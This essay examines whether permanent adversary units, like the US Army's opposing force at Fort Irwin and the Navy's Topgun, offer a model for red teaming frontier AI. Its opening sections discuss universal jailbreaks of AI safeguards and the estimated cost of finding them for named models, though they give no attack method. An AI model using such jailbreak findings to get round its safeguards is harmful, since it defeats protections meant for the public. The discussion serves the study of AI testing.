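# Permanent adversary units as a model for red teaming frontier AI

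## What permanent adversary units are and why AI testing might need them

A red team is a group that an organisation assigns to attack or deceive its own systems, plans or staff in order to find their weaknesses. Many red teams form for a single test and disband after reporting what they found. A permanent adversary unit is a red team that continues to exist between tests, with its own staff, budget and records, and attacks the same kind of target for years. The US Army keeps such units at Fort Irwin in California, Fort Polk in Louisiana and Hohenfels in Germany, where professional soldiers play the enemy against one visiting brigade after another. By contrast, the 2023 event at the hacker conference DEF CON, the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time, lasted only as long as the conference.

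*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours of red and blue teams to an early nineteenth-century Prussian war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. Companies and governments now use red teams on AI models too, but these teams are often short-lived. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, calls the usual practice "episodic" because a team may find something important in one version of a model, and nobody applies the same pressure to the next. Armies faced a similar problem long ago, and some responded by setting up permanent units to play the enemy.

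### The vocabulary, in one small exercise

Suppose a museum wants to know whether its night guards could stop a thief. It hires three people, the red team, to try to carry a marked crate out of the storeroom one night this month. In a military exercise, the opposing force does this job. *Army Intel on Opposing Force*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a 2007 US Army manual under which this force should be an "uncooperative sparring partner". The guards are the blue force, the side under test. The deputy director and two umpires are exercise control. They set the rules (nobody touches a real painting, everyone stops at the whistle), decide disputed outcomes and can overrule either side.

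The museum has free play if the three thieves can choose the night, the door and the cover story, and can actually get away with the crate. The U.S. Army's *Combat Training Center Program* (2018), the regulation for the sites named above, likewise calls for a "freethinking" opposing force "with an equal chance to win".

In scripting, by contrast, someone fixes events or outcomes in advance, or changes them during play, so that they no longer depend on what the two sides do. Control might order the thieves to come through the loading dock at two in the morning. Or, if the thieves have the crate in their van by midnight, control might order it back and restart the night with the dock locked. Some of this is legitimate. A museum that wants its guards to practise the dock procedure has good reason to send thieves to the dock, and the Army's regulation likewise lets organisers adjust the opposing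 force's capabilities to suit the training objectives. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) warns against scripting so much that predetermined events constrain the players' decisions or the controllers become a "dominant player" themselves. Scripting does the most damage when somebody reports the result as though the winning side had earned it.

Suppose that during an exercise a guard glimpses a figure on a camera and reaches for his radio just as the attackers' van pulls out. Nobody will ram the van to test whether he could have stopped it, so an umpire decides. This ruling on what an attack achieved is called adjudication, and a generous umpire can score a defeat as a draw even though the events are the same.

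Finally, the thieves report that no one checked their badges at the dock. The museum buys a badge reader and circulates a memo, but the finding is closed only when another test shows that the fix works, so the thieves have to try the dock again and fail. Majumdar and colleagues want AI developers to follow the same process, logging each problem, ranking it by risk, fixing it, and checking that the fix has not created a new one. Without that, they write, red teaming is merely "performative".

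### What there is to attack in an AI model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can answer questions, write software and, as agents, carry out tasks on a computer. Knowledge that helps a chemistry student may also help a poisoner, so developers use training, filters and monitoring to try to stop models from giving dangerous help. These measures are called safeguards, and a jailbreak is a way past them. Universal jailbreaks are more serious than those that work for only one question, because a single method gets a model past its safeguards across many harmful requests.

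By late 2025 the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests frontier models, had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, though its experts needed more and more time for some models. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000, but broke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold.

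Finding vulnerabilities in the best-defended models has become expensive, skilled work. A team that assembles for a weekend may find none and conclude that none exist. This is the main reason to ask whether AI testing needs permanent adversaries.

### What permanence might buy

People who attack the same kind of target every month should get better at it. One example in the Ministry of Defence's handbook is the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit, which used war games from 1942 to 1945 to study how German submarines attacked convoys. Its early games correctly suggested that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships instead of firing from outside the convoy, and the unit later foresaw the acoustic torpedo. This supports the idea that a standing unit can learn how its enemy fights, though the handbook exists to promote wargaming. Nobody gave a temporary team the same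 problem, so we don't know how much a good one could have learned in a fortnight.

Another advantage of a permanent unit is that its members remember past attacks. Thieves who got through the museum's dock in March will think of trying it again in October, after a contractor has rewired the badge reader. But an institution can keep that knowledge without keeping the people. *Human-on-the-Bridge* proposes turning each discovery into a test that developers can run on every later version of a system. A good library of these tests could replace the attackers if most of what matters in an attack can be written down, but it will become less useful over time if much of it is skill that can't be.

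A permanent unit could also make results comparable over time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A one-off team could not have measured that change, because it tests only once. But the time depends on both the strength of the safeguards and the skill of the attackers, and Davies stresses that attackers and defenders evolve in response to each other. The safeguards improved by more than the figures suggest if the institute's team became more skilled over those six months, and by less if its best people left.

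It is uncertain how much such comparisons can show. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's membership and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome significantly. This weakens comparisons between two one-off teams, and also between a permanent unit's results before and after half its staff leave. FAR.AI compared four models fairly by testing them under identical conditions, which required a fixed procedure but no long history. To repeat the comparison next year, somebody would need to keep the procedure intact.

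The remaining advantage is political, because a unit with its own budget and a recognised duty to bring bad news may be able to resist pressure that an individual could not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Red Team Insights* observes that almost no employee speaks freely in front of the boss about how the organisation runs. Nakasone and Goldstein (2025), at Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security, want national security planners to institutionalise red teaming for a related reason, which is that too many planners treat it as an ad hoc exercise.

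A unit meant to be permanent can still be cut in the next budget, though. The US Army defunded its red-team school in 2021 and moved the $2.5 million to other priorities, as Oren (2026) recounts in *Maximize Your Returns*. In September 2025 it removed the designated red-team posts from its divisions, according to The Forge's *Farewell US Army's Red Team, Long Live Red Teaming*. Those red teamers mostly criticised plans and did not play the enemy in the field, but an AI company's adversary unit would not obviously be harder to cut.

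### What permanence might cost

A unit that has played the same enemy for ten years may still be using that enemy's outdated tactics, but units can adapt. For example, the US Navy set up a programme in the early 1970s to work out how the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines, and the programme later turned to terrorism and security in port. Attacks on AI models probably become outdated faster than tactics in submarine warfare, since developers build each round of safeguards with the last round of jailbreaks in mind.

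Home advantage also makes the results harder to interpret. The opposing force at Fort Irwin fights on the same ground all year, so when a visiting brigade loses, the loss partly reflects its own weaknesses and partly its opponents' knowledge of the terrain. An AI red team that has spent years on one company's models would have a similar advantage. Its familiarity helps it find flaws, but its results may overstate how easily an outsider would find them.

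Friendship is another problem, because people who work beside each other for years find it awkward to keep humiliating their colleagues. The Defense Science Board, in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), lists among the typical causes of failure that the bureaucracy "captures" the red team, sometimes because the team tries to guess what its sponsor wants. But the report gives no support for simply keeping the two sides apart. The Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also found that red teams with too little contact with the blue side end up as sideline critics. It describes missile-defence red teams that hardly interacted with the programme's engineers and whose work had little effect on the programme. A red team needs enough contact with the target's staff for them to listen, but that much contact also lets friendships form.

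The last worry is that a permanent unit will settle into a single style of attack. The Ministry of Defence cautions that players with common experiences and perspectives may limit the quality of a game. Oren, who wants trained red-team members inside Army units throughout planning, also wants them to differ in rank, age, background and service. From the 1990s, the American missile-defence organisation ran a programme that deliberately used people with no expertise in defeating missile defences, because the programme's founders feared that experts were overlooking simple countermeasures. Each mission had a fresh group of about half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees, who worked without classified information. Several of the groups' devices reached real flight tests, but the Defense Science Board could not tell whether the work had much impact on the missile-defence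 programme.

All of these arguments, for and against, are hypotheses. The Board thought an organisation's culture would matter much more to red teaming than attempts to institutionalise it.

### Permanence, independence and free play

The missile-defence programme suggests that permanence does not guarantee good results. It lasted for years and its teams had wide latitude, but it may have changed very little. Permanence concerns how long a unit lasts, independence concerns whether the people under test or their superiors can punish or silence it, and free play concerns what the adversary may do once the test begins. Writers on red teaming often conflate the three, but a unit can have any one of them without the others.

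A red team can be independent without being permanent. One example is the commission that the US Congress created in the late 1990s to reassess the ballistic missile threat. It reported in 1998 and had no continuing role as an adversary. The Defense Science Board thought that it had perhaps the greatest effect of any outside red-team effort on the management of missile defence. That judgement deserves a little caution, because the commission's chairman was Donald Rumsfeld, and by 2003 the Board reported to him as Secretary of Defense.

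The US government's own centre for testing AI models is a permanent division of the Commerce Department with $10 million a year, but its independence is currently not secure. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that a White House office had recently asked its staff to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Some observers think the White House connection could bring the centre prominence and money. It could also make an unwelcome finding easier to suppress. There is the same doubt about the independence of outside evaluators with lasting access to AI companies.

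The museum example can also show free play on its own. Suppose the director asks two of his own employees to spend a weekend trying to steal the crate. They can use any means they like, but they must bring the results to him alone, and he can shred their report on Monday morning.

Free play is also the easiest of the three to withdraw while still appearing to allow it. The organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002 promised the adversary commander some free play, but the exercise was scripted after the adversary won.

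### Five questions for any adversary

Readers can learn more about a red team from the answers to five questions than from its title: who pays and commands the adversary, what it may do, who rules on the outcome, who sees the result, and who must act on it. The same questions make it possible to compare a red team at an air base with one at an AI laboratory.

Most evaluators of AI depend on the developer for access. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists goes further and complains that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select, which is an overstatement given the government testers in London and Washington. The Navy's submarine programme was better arranged, with stable funding, detailed access to its target, and oversight by a senior official who was outside the submarine programme's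 management and could order corrections.

Written rules partly determine what the adversary may do. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025) urge AI red teams to borrow formal rules of engagement from cybersecurity, so that each side can hold the other to account. Other limits are less formal. One red teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described discussions that never went beyond an assigned list of keywords.

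The classic warning about adjudication is the Japanese navy's four-day war game of its plan for the battle of Midway, held in May 1942. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against the Japanese side. Someone also asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank, as they later did in the battle, and the vague reply suggested that no plan existed.

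Keeping a red team's results secret lets an organisation hide a defeat, but the Defense Science Board also counts leaks among the causes of red team failure, because decision-makers stop trusting a team that talks to outsiders.

The duty to act is the easiest to forget. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) describes serving in 2012 and 2013 on the standing red team of US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. The command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team disputed both assumptions. The planners acknowledged the alternatives but did little with them, because no rule required them to present the objections to the commander or explain why they had set them aside. Gerber proposes a rule requiring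 both, but she does not think every command needs a permanent red team.

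## The US Army's opposing force at the National Training Center

The opposing force is based at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, which covers about 1,000 square miles of the Mojave Desert. By February 1999 the center was starting its 199th round of visiting units, according to testimony in the House Armed Services Committee's *Review of Combat Training Center Operations* (1999). Even after so many rounds, the Army knows much more about why the opposing force wins than about how much it improves the units that face it.

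### Why the Army built it

After Vietnam the Army was short of money and switching to volunteers, while the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies were building up their tank forces. In 1973 Arab armies with similar tactics and equipment had early successes against Israel before losing the war. According to a short U.S. Army history of the centre, the Army's existing exercises were poor preparation for such an enemy because umpires had to judge for themselves what each weapon had done. Longer-range weapons and faster vehicles also meant that units needed more room than they had at home. The Army considered about a dozen posts in the US and Canada and chose Fort Irwin in August 1979.

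Commanders were another obstacle to realistic training. *Battlefield Realism* (Warnick and Smith, 1981), a study for the Army Research Institute, cites earlier interviews with soldiers whom the Army had trained to fight like Soviet troops. Some said that brigade and battalion commanders did not want to face them, because the commanders would lose, and a bad result in the Army's regular evaluations could damage an officer's career. At Fort Irwin, the opposing force is permanently stationed, so visiting commanders cannot choose a different opponent.

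The designers also wanted data on how units performed under realistic conditions. In 1976 Major General Paul Gorman, a senior training officer, complained that ordinary units sent in little of this information, and he proposed a giant simulated battlefield that would supply it. Jon Bate and Theo Lipsky, two Army officers, describe this in *A Clearer Mirror*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

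### Inside a rotation

Soldiers call a visit to the centre a rotation. *A Preliminary Analysis of National Training Center Force-On-Force Performance* (Nichols, 1987) describes the early rotations, in which a battalion of several hundred soldiers fought about six battles against the opposing force in two weeks, attacking in roughly half of them and defending in the rest. Each battalion also carried out three missions with live ammunition on a firing range. According to *Military Readiness* (1999), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, an active unit in the late 1990s could expect a rotation about once every 18 months, while some National Guard brigades came only once every eight years.

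The two sides fight with lasers instead of bullets. Every weapon sends out a coded beam, and every soldier and vehicle carries sensors. When a suitable weapon hits a soldier, his sensors signal that he is dead. The code identifies the type of weapon, so a rifle cannot destroy a tank. The system does much of the judging that umpires used to do by eye, and its results are harder to dispute. Warnick and Smith found that troops in an earlier laser exercise often thought they had chosen good cover and were surprised to be hit.

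Observer-controllers are experienced officers and sergeants who follow the visiting unit, coach its leaders and help run the exercise. After a battle they lead an after-action review, in which the unit goes over what it meant to do, what happened and why. At the end of the rotation the centre compiles these reviews and the loss figures into a package for the unit to take home. Brigadier General William Webster, who commanded the centre in 1999, told the House committee that his staff did not grade, rate or compare units. Warnick and Smith had recommended this policy before the centre opened. They warned that commanders would press the centre to "water down" the opposing force if a rotation could make or break careers.

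### How the regiment wins with older equipment

By the late 1990s the enemy at Fort Irwin was the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, under Colonel John Rosenberger. In *Insights from the National Training Center’s Opposing Force, Pt. 1*, he asks how his regiment could win almost every battle with technology from the 1960s and 1970s. The regiment lost about 40 percent of its people every year, like the rest of the Army, and had to train around 1,000 newcomers. He did not accept that extra practice and knowledge of the ground fully explained its success.

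He begins with stable teams. The regiment's tanks, infantry, artillery and engineers lived, trained and fought together all year. A visiting brigade was usually a temporary collection of units from different divisions or bases, and many of its leaders did not know each other. In the regiment, people recognised one another's voices on the radio and knew who was reliable.

Training was narrow and repetitive. Soldiers learned from only three manuals, and each company practised a handful of drills. They first learned to use the terrain by walking over it. Everyone, from new sergeants to the regimental commander, had to pass written and oral exams and practical tests before fighting with the regiment. Each training session ended in a review, and anyone who had fallen short of the standard repeated the task until they met it. In this way the regiment fixed the problems it found in its own performance,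 and Rosenberger says the schedule always included time for this.

Before a battle, the commander set out what the regiment had to achieve, and his staff played through three or four plans against the enemy's likely moves. According to Rosenberger's *Insights from the National Training Center’s Opposing Force, Pt. 3*, the subordinate commanders then explained their orders back to him to show that they had understood, and the staff played out each version of the battle on a map. Seven or eight hours after the order, the commanders gathered around a large model of the ground. Scout leaders walked their routes across it and described where they would hide and what they would watch for. Every other commander then walked through his own part, while the chief of staff ruled on how each clash would turn out. They could rehearse two or three versions in two hours. Each unit then held its own rehearsal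 with all its vehicle commanders, which helps explain how a corporal could sometimes be leading a company by the end of a battle.

During the fighting, the regiment immediately replaced any scout team that failed to reach its post. Commanders constantly told each other what they could see, and the colonel mostly listened.

This picture of a well-run unit is convincing, but much of it depended on practice. Rosenberger says that the visiting brigades lacked the time and money to train often enough, and that the regiment coped with its turnover by training frequently. The Army later reorganised its brigades as permanent mixed teams, much as he had wanted, but a reader commenting on a republication of his essay wrote that the opposing force still regularly beat them. If the reader is right, stable teams explain at most part of the opposing force's success.

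Officers in the regiment today put practice first. Captain Jake Thomas, who runs its information warfare section, has fought eight to ten battles a year there for seven years, according to Breaking Defense's February 2026 news report *California jammin’*. That is around 60 battles, far more than an officer in an ordinary brigade is likely to fight at the centre.

### What the wins measure

Rosenberger gives no tally of wins and losses. Nichols gives the most detailed figures, taken from the take-home packages of 64 battalions that trained at the centre between February 1982 and January 1985. On average, the visiting battalions fared as follows.

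| | Visitors attacking | Visitors defending |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their vehicles lost | 45% | 54% |
| Share of their tanks lost | 65% | 73% |
| Vehicles lost for each enemy vehicle destroyed | 2.9 | 0.5 |

The visiting units did very badly when they attacked. When they defended, they destroyed about two enemy vehicles for every one they lost, but still ended up too weak to go on fighting. Nichols writes in her executive summary that the opposing force had a much higher kill ratio in both kinds of mission, but her own results contradict this for the visitors' defensive battles. The visitors' losses in those battles were so heavy because the centre sent a force representing a whole Soviet-style regiment against a single battalion. Exercise control decides how many enemy vehicles take the field, so a defeat partly reflects that decision.

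The opposing force also had advantages unrelated to its tactics. It trained in the field more than 200 days a year, which the Army's own history acknowledges gave it a "home field" advantage. The *Report on Staff Trip to Army Training Facilities* describes the opposing forces at Fort Irwin and Fort Polk as fully manned, while visiting units often arrived without many of their junior commanders. The visitors had newer equipment, but they drew their tanks and fighting vehicles from a worn-out pool at the centre, and GAO reported that breakdowns kept about 15 percent of crews out of training on an average day. Many crews also had to learn an older model than the one they used at home.

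Another reader of Rosenberger's essay suggested sending the regiment to Fort Polk as a visitor, which would be a good test of home advantage. Nichols's data allow a loosely similar comparison because her sample included two battalions from the opposing force, which took a shorter evaluation of their own. They did not perform very differently from the visitors in the two missions for which she had data. If that result held up, it would mean that much of the opposing force's edge came from its role and its numbers, and less from having better soldiers. But two battalions are far too few to settle the matter, and Nichols gives no separate figures for them.

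The opposing force's wins are decent evidence that it is skilled at its particular job in a particular place. They can't be used to judge whether the visiting units are learning, which requires following those units over time.

### Do the visitors improve?

Warnick and Smith came closest to doing this, although they finished before the centre opened. They first interviewed soldiers from the 194th Armored Brigade who had taken part in a 1978 exercise at Fort Irwin. About 19 platoons had each tried to hold a position against a larger force that attacked in Soviet formations, with smoke, tear gas and radio jamming. The researchers used these interviews to write a questionnaire for a Marine Corps test of a light anti-tank vehicle, in which two sides repeated three missions many times with laser scoring. They surveyed 124 participants, about two-thirds of those in the fighting units, and then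 interviewed them in groups. Of the 124, 77 had fought on the American side and 47 as the opposing force.

Among the 77, 70 said that regular manoeuvres against such an opponent would increase their skills, and 63 said it would increase their interest in training. Only 24 had found any part of their job they needed to change. Most had learned to do familiar things faster and with fewer mistakes, such as moving before the enemy could find them or opening fire at the right range. Units needed four or five battles before they were composed enough to handle the assault, so a rotation with three defensive battles would end before many of them reached that point. Participants estimated that proper preparation would take four to eight weeks.

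These results are encouraging, but they are mostly opinions about what regular training would do. The study had no comparison group that trained for the same time against an ordinary opponent. It also could not separate the effect of the enemy from the effect of the lasers, which Warnick and Smith thought might explain some of the enthusiasm. Because the test repeated each mission on the same ground, participants could learn which landmark meant that an enemy tank was in range. Warnick and Smith say that participants might have judged distance less accurately anywhere else.

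The test director, Colonel R. H. Thompson, was more impressed. His Marines had often lost at first, although their officers thought them well trained. By the end he believed they could beat any force of their size in the world. He was judging his own test, but he had watched the same people fight for months, which few others at the time had done.

The opponent in that test was a temporary mix of Marines and soldiers under a first lieutenant with less than three years' service, and it learned the Soviet system in a few weeks. So a temporary adversary can beat a good unit and expose its weaknesses, at least if it has good teachers. Here the teachers came from a standing Army detachment at Fort Hood, which collected information on Soviet tactics and trained other units to use them. The 1978 exercise is a better argument for permanence. By 1980 most of its participants had moved on, and those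 who remained complained that the brigade and the Army had lost its lessons because nobody had written enough of them down.

Later studies did little to measure improvement. For *Impact of the Army's National Training Center* (1984), GAO surveyed units before and after their visits, and expected benefits in the long term as more soldiers repeated the training. For its 1999 report, GAO surveyed the commanders of all 123 active battalions that had trained at the Army's three centres in the previous fiscal year. Most of the 96 who replied rated the training favourably, but GAO concluded that the Army "does not know the extent" to which the exercises were making units better, even though the centres cost about $1 billion a year.

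A unit may soon lose what it learned at the centre because its members move on. A commander at Fort Hood told GAO that his battalion was mostly untrained again within 30 days of returning from Fort Irwin. It had given back 16 tank crew members borrowed for the rotation, and many of its platoon leaders had left or changed jobs. Those soldiers may well have taken what they learned to their next posts, which would help the Army as a whole without improving the battalion's own training. Webster, who ran the centre, told the House committee that units arrived less well prepared than they had six or seven years earlier, but significantly better trained than in the mid-1980s. That was his impression, and much else in the Army had changed since then.

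There is stronger evidence that the centre finds weaknesses. Grossman (1994), in *Battalion-Level Command and Control at the National Training Center*, a study for the research organisation RAND, found that battalion staffs had trouble making adequate plans, managing preparations and influencing a battle once it began. Rosenberger complained of much the same faults about five years later. The opposing force had evidently exposed real problems that the Army had not fixed.

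Bate and Lipsky examined whether units could judge their own condition before they arrived. They built a dataset of 56 battles fought by cavalry units by reviewing more than 500 documents by hand. The units' ratings of their own training had almost no correlation with the scores observers later gave them (−0.009). This could mean that a hard opponent reveals what self-assessment misses. However, the sample is small, and the centres often adjust the intensity of the opposing force to suit the visiting unit. A strong unit facing a harder enemy might then score no better than a weak unit facing an easier one, which would remove the correlation even if both had rated themselves accurately.

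A convincing study would train some units against a dedicated opponent and others against an improvised one for the same number of days, then test both groups against an enemy that neither had met. None of these researchers had the chance to run such a study.

### When organisers hold the enemy back

In 1999 nearly half the commanders who answered GAO's survey said their units had been only somewhat or marginally ready for battalion-level tasks. The centres responded by restricting the opposing force. They capped its use of chemical weapons, mines and artillery, and its commander had to ask permission to fire more than his allowance. At night its scouts could destroy only a set number of vehicles with artillery, so that the visiting unit would have enough left to start its mission in the morning.

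This is scripting, but there is a decent case for it, because a battalion that loses most of its tanks early on won't learn much about attacking. The danger of scripting is that a commander goes home believing he did well. One Army official told GAO that many commanders left with an unrealistically high opinion of their units. Webster denied that visitors found the training too easy, and said the centre made it about as tough as they could stand. He and GAO could both be right, because an exercise can exhaust a weak unit and still be much easier than a war.

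The restrictions also make the record of battles unreliable unless somebody writes them down. Bate and Lipsky had no data on how hard the opposing force had fought in each battle they studied, and they considered this the most important gap in their analysis.

### Keeping the enemy up to date

The opposing force began as an imitation of the Soviet army, and imitating it accurately had drawbacks. In the Marine Corps test, Soviet doctrine frustrated many of the soldiers who played the enemy because it gave them so little freedom, especially in defence, and the repetition bored them. Their opponents doubted that any real army would charge across open ground without using cover. Warnick and Smith replied that German accounts of the Second World War described such attacks. Requiring an adversary to behave like a particular enemy takes away some of its free play, and this restriction is worthwhile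 only while that enemy remains the likely one.

In 1999, eight years after the Soviet Union dissolved, GAO found that Fort Irwin and Hohenfels were still mostly using a Soviet threat model from the 1970s. American troops had by then served in Somalia, Haiti and Bosnia, but Fort Irwin offered no urban combat and usually limited civilians to a single roadblock. The centre's own commanding general told GAO that the 1991 Gulf War had taught potential enemies not to fight the US in open country, and that future wars would move into cities. But the regiment's modified vehicles, three manuals and well-practised drills all suited tank battles in a desert, so the things that made it so good also made it hard to change. Fort Polk, which trained lighter forces, made much more use of mock villages, civilians and simulated terrorist attacks.

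The Army planned new tactics and scenarios for all three centres by the end of 2000. After years of fighting insurgents, it turned back towards preparing to fight powerful states. In 2018 the Army announced that its opposing forces had to reflect new Russian and Chinese methods, as well as armed groups with drones and guided missiles. *At National Training Center, Soldiers Now Train for What They Dread* (2019) describes the result at Fort Irwin, where visiting brigades defended the fictional country of Atropia against its northern neighbour, Donovia. The centre could jam their radios and disrupt their GPS.

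By February 2026 the regiment was also using generative AI. Breaking Defense reports that the regiment floods the training area with disinformation, including fake orders in the voices of visiting commanders. It clones the voices from speeches and ceremonies posted online. Colonel Kevin Black, who commands the regiment, said that it had tested these methods successfully. The regiment also watches the video from visitors' drones. Inexperienced operators sometimes leave their own coordinates on the screen, and the regiment responds with a simulated strike.

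Jamming seldom cuts off a visiting brigade completely, because the brigade has several backup systems. But the backups are slower and show less, so commanders fall behind events and send their forces forward piecemeal, and the regiment defeats those forces one by one. These accounts come from the regiment's own officers, who gave no figures for how often the tricks work. The regiment also has far more jammers and drones than a typical brigade, so its success may partly reflect its equipment. That was not true of the regiment Rosenberger described.

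Still, a unit that once spent years imitating an army that no longer existed now attacks visitors with techniques that many of them have not met before. Black thinks ordinary brigades could copy its habit of letting junior leaders switch to a backup network without waiting for permission. They could not easily get as much practice, because the Army has no feasible way to give every brigade that many battles.

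## Adversary squadrons in US fighter training

The US Navy and Air Force created permanent adversary units several years before the Army opened its centre at Fort Irwin. Over North Vietnam, both services fought the same enemy before and after a bombing pause that lasted from late 1968 to early 1972. During the pause the Navy changed how it trained its fighter crews, and the Air Force mostly did not. This difference makes it possible to use combat results to check the value of training against a realistic opponent, which none of the studies of Fort Irwin could do.

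### Missiles that passed their tests

Between 1965 and 1968, American pilots shot down 118 North Vietnamese fighters and lost 55 aircraft to them, a kill ratio of 2.1 to 1 (Angevine, 2020, *Adapting to Disruption*). The services had expected a much higher ratio after the Korean War. *Why America’s Air-to-Air Kill Ratio Dropped So Much During the Vietnam War* (2025) notes that the well-known 8-to-1 ratio for Korea counted only F-86 fighters on patrol missions, which makes the comparison shaky. Kill ratios also exclude aircraft lost to other causes, which made up most American losses. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts total American losses in the 1965–1968 bombing campaign at almost 1,000 aircraft, so enemy fighters caused only about one in 18.

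The enemy flew Soviet-designed MiGs. The main American fighter, the F-4 Phantom, was less agile and at first had no gun, so its crews relied on radar-guided Sparrow and heat-seeking Sidewinder missiles. Prewar tests had predicted hit rates of 71 percent for the Sparrow and 65 percent for the Sidewinder. In combat, fewer than 9 percent of Sparrows and about 15 percent of the early Sidewinders brought down an aircraft.

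Angevine attributes the gap to how the services ran the tests. They fired almost all the missiles at drones that flew at high altitude without manoeuvring, and many of the drones had artificially strong radar returns. When a missile missed, the testers blamed poor maintenance or a badly run test and discounted the failure.

### The Ault report

The Navy's air-to-air results got worse in early 1968, and its senior admiral ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out why. Watts (2008), in *US Combat Training, Operational Art, and Strategic Competence*, writes that Ault also had to find fixes that would at least triple performance. Ault's team spent three months following the missiles from the factory to firing. The team's report, the Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), is usually called the Ault report. American pilots had fired almost 600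 missiles and could expect about one kill for every ten attempts. War on the Rocks counts nearly 360 engagements in which those missiles were fired.

The team found "a virtual jungle of problems" rather than the few major faults it had hoped to find. Manufacturers spent as little as they could on quality control. Ships' crews handled delicate missiles roughly, and the report says that "missiles treated like bombs frequently perform like bombs". The aircraft's computers were designed for a bomber flying straight and high, but the real fights were low and twisting.

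The report breaks a Sparrow shot into stages and multiplies the chances of success at each. In combat, the missile and the aircraft's control system worked 34 percent of the time, the missile fired properly 75 percent of the time, the crew did its part 68 percent of the time, and the fuse worked 74 percent of the time. The overall success rate comes to 13 percent. Perfect crews would have raised it only to about 19 percent, so training could not make the Sparrow reliable, though it could teach pilots to use other weapons.

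Only a small share of the report's 242 recommendations concerned aircrew training, but the report found that experienced pilots from a Navy evaluation squadron, practising on an instrumented range, took about half their simulated shots from outside the missile's limits. It also says that the Navy had gradually lost expertise and continuity in fighter weapons since 1960, when it closed the Fleet Air Gunnery Unit. The report recommended opening a new weapons school at Miramar, near San Diego, for a trial period.

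Some of the knowledge had survived among pilots of the older F-8 Crusader, which still had guns. They had kept up their own dogfighting programme, and the Navy sent some of them to help Ault. Angevine says this is why the report's call for a school was no surprise.

### An enemy in a different aircraft

The Navy Fighter Weapons School, better known as Topgun, graduated its first class in April 1969. Its instructors, many with combat experience, played the enemy in smaller aircraft that performed much like MiGs, such as the A-4, which stood in for the MiG-17. Students therefore no longer practised only against other Phantoms, which turned like their own aircraft and were about as easy to see. The course included 75 hours in the classroom and 45 in the air. Instructors told students to avoid using the Sparrow missile and taught them to use the Sidewinder well.

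The school was small. It began as a department of the Phantom training squadron, as HistoryNet describes, and became a separate squadron only in 1972. It reached the rest of the fleet by sending its graduates back to their squadrons to teach, and more than 200 had returned by mid-1972.

### The scores before and after

The Navy's kill ratio is usually put at about 2.4 to 1 before the bombing pause and 12 to 1 after it, while the Air Force's stayed near 2 to 1.

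| | MiGs shot down | Aircraft lost to MiGs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, 1965–1968 | 34 | 14 | 2.4 |
| Navy, Oct 1967–Oct 1968 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Navy Phantoms only, Oct 1967–Oct 1968 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Navy Phantoms, Jan 1972–Jan 1973 | 24 | 2 | 12 |
| Air Force, 1965–1968 | 84 | 41 | 2.0 |
| Air Force, Oct 1967–Mar 1968 | 27 | 24 | 1.1 |
| Air Force, 1972–1973 | 48 | 24 | 2.0 |

The Navy's total before the pause comes from The Aviation Geek Club's *A Memorable Day*, and its other counts come from Watts. The Air Force counts come from Angevine, except the 1965–1968 total, which is approximate because it is the figures for both services minus the Navy's. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Topgun Getting It Right* gives the Navy's later ratio as 12.5 to 1, probably because it includes a Marine Phantom's kill that Watts leaves out.

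The usual figures hold up, but the size of the improvement depends on the starting point. Watts reports a twenty-four-fold improvement for the Navy because he starts from the Phantoms' last 13 months before the pause, when they lost twice as many aircraft as they shot down. The Navy ordered the Ault review because of that bad run, and an unusually bad run tends to be followed by a better one even if nothing changes. The Navy's kill ratio improved about fivefold compared with the whole period from 1965 to 1968. Angevine writes that the Air Force's ratio declined, but by his own counts it nearly doubled if the starting point is the winter of 1967–68.

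The Navy's ratio of 12 is also based on only two losses, and a third would have cut it to 8. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, gives about a 1 percent chance of a gap this wide between the two services in 1972–73 if they had been equally good. The figure for the change in the Navy's own results is about 4 percent. Luck alone therefore probably does not explain either result, although the test treats every shoot-down as independent and a single fight could produce several.

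### What else had changed

Watts calls the Navy's two periods "as close to a controlled experiment as can be found in actual combat experience". In both, Navy Phantoms flew strikes into the same areas against mostly the same types of MiG, and by the second the enemy's fighter force had grown from 150 aircraft to about 265. He mentions that the Navy also had an improved Sidewinder but gives it little weight.

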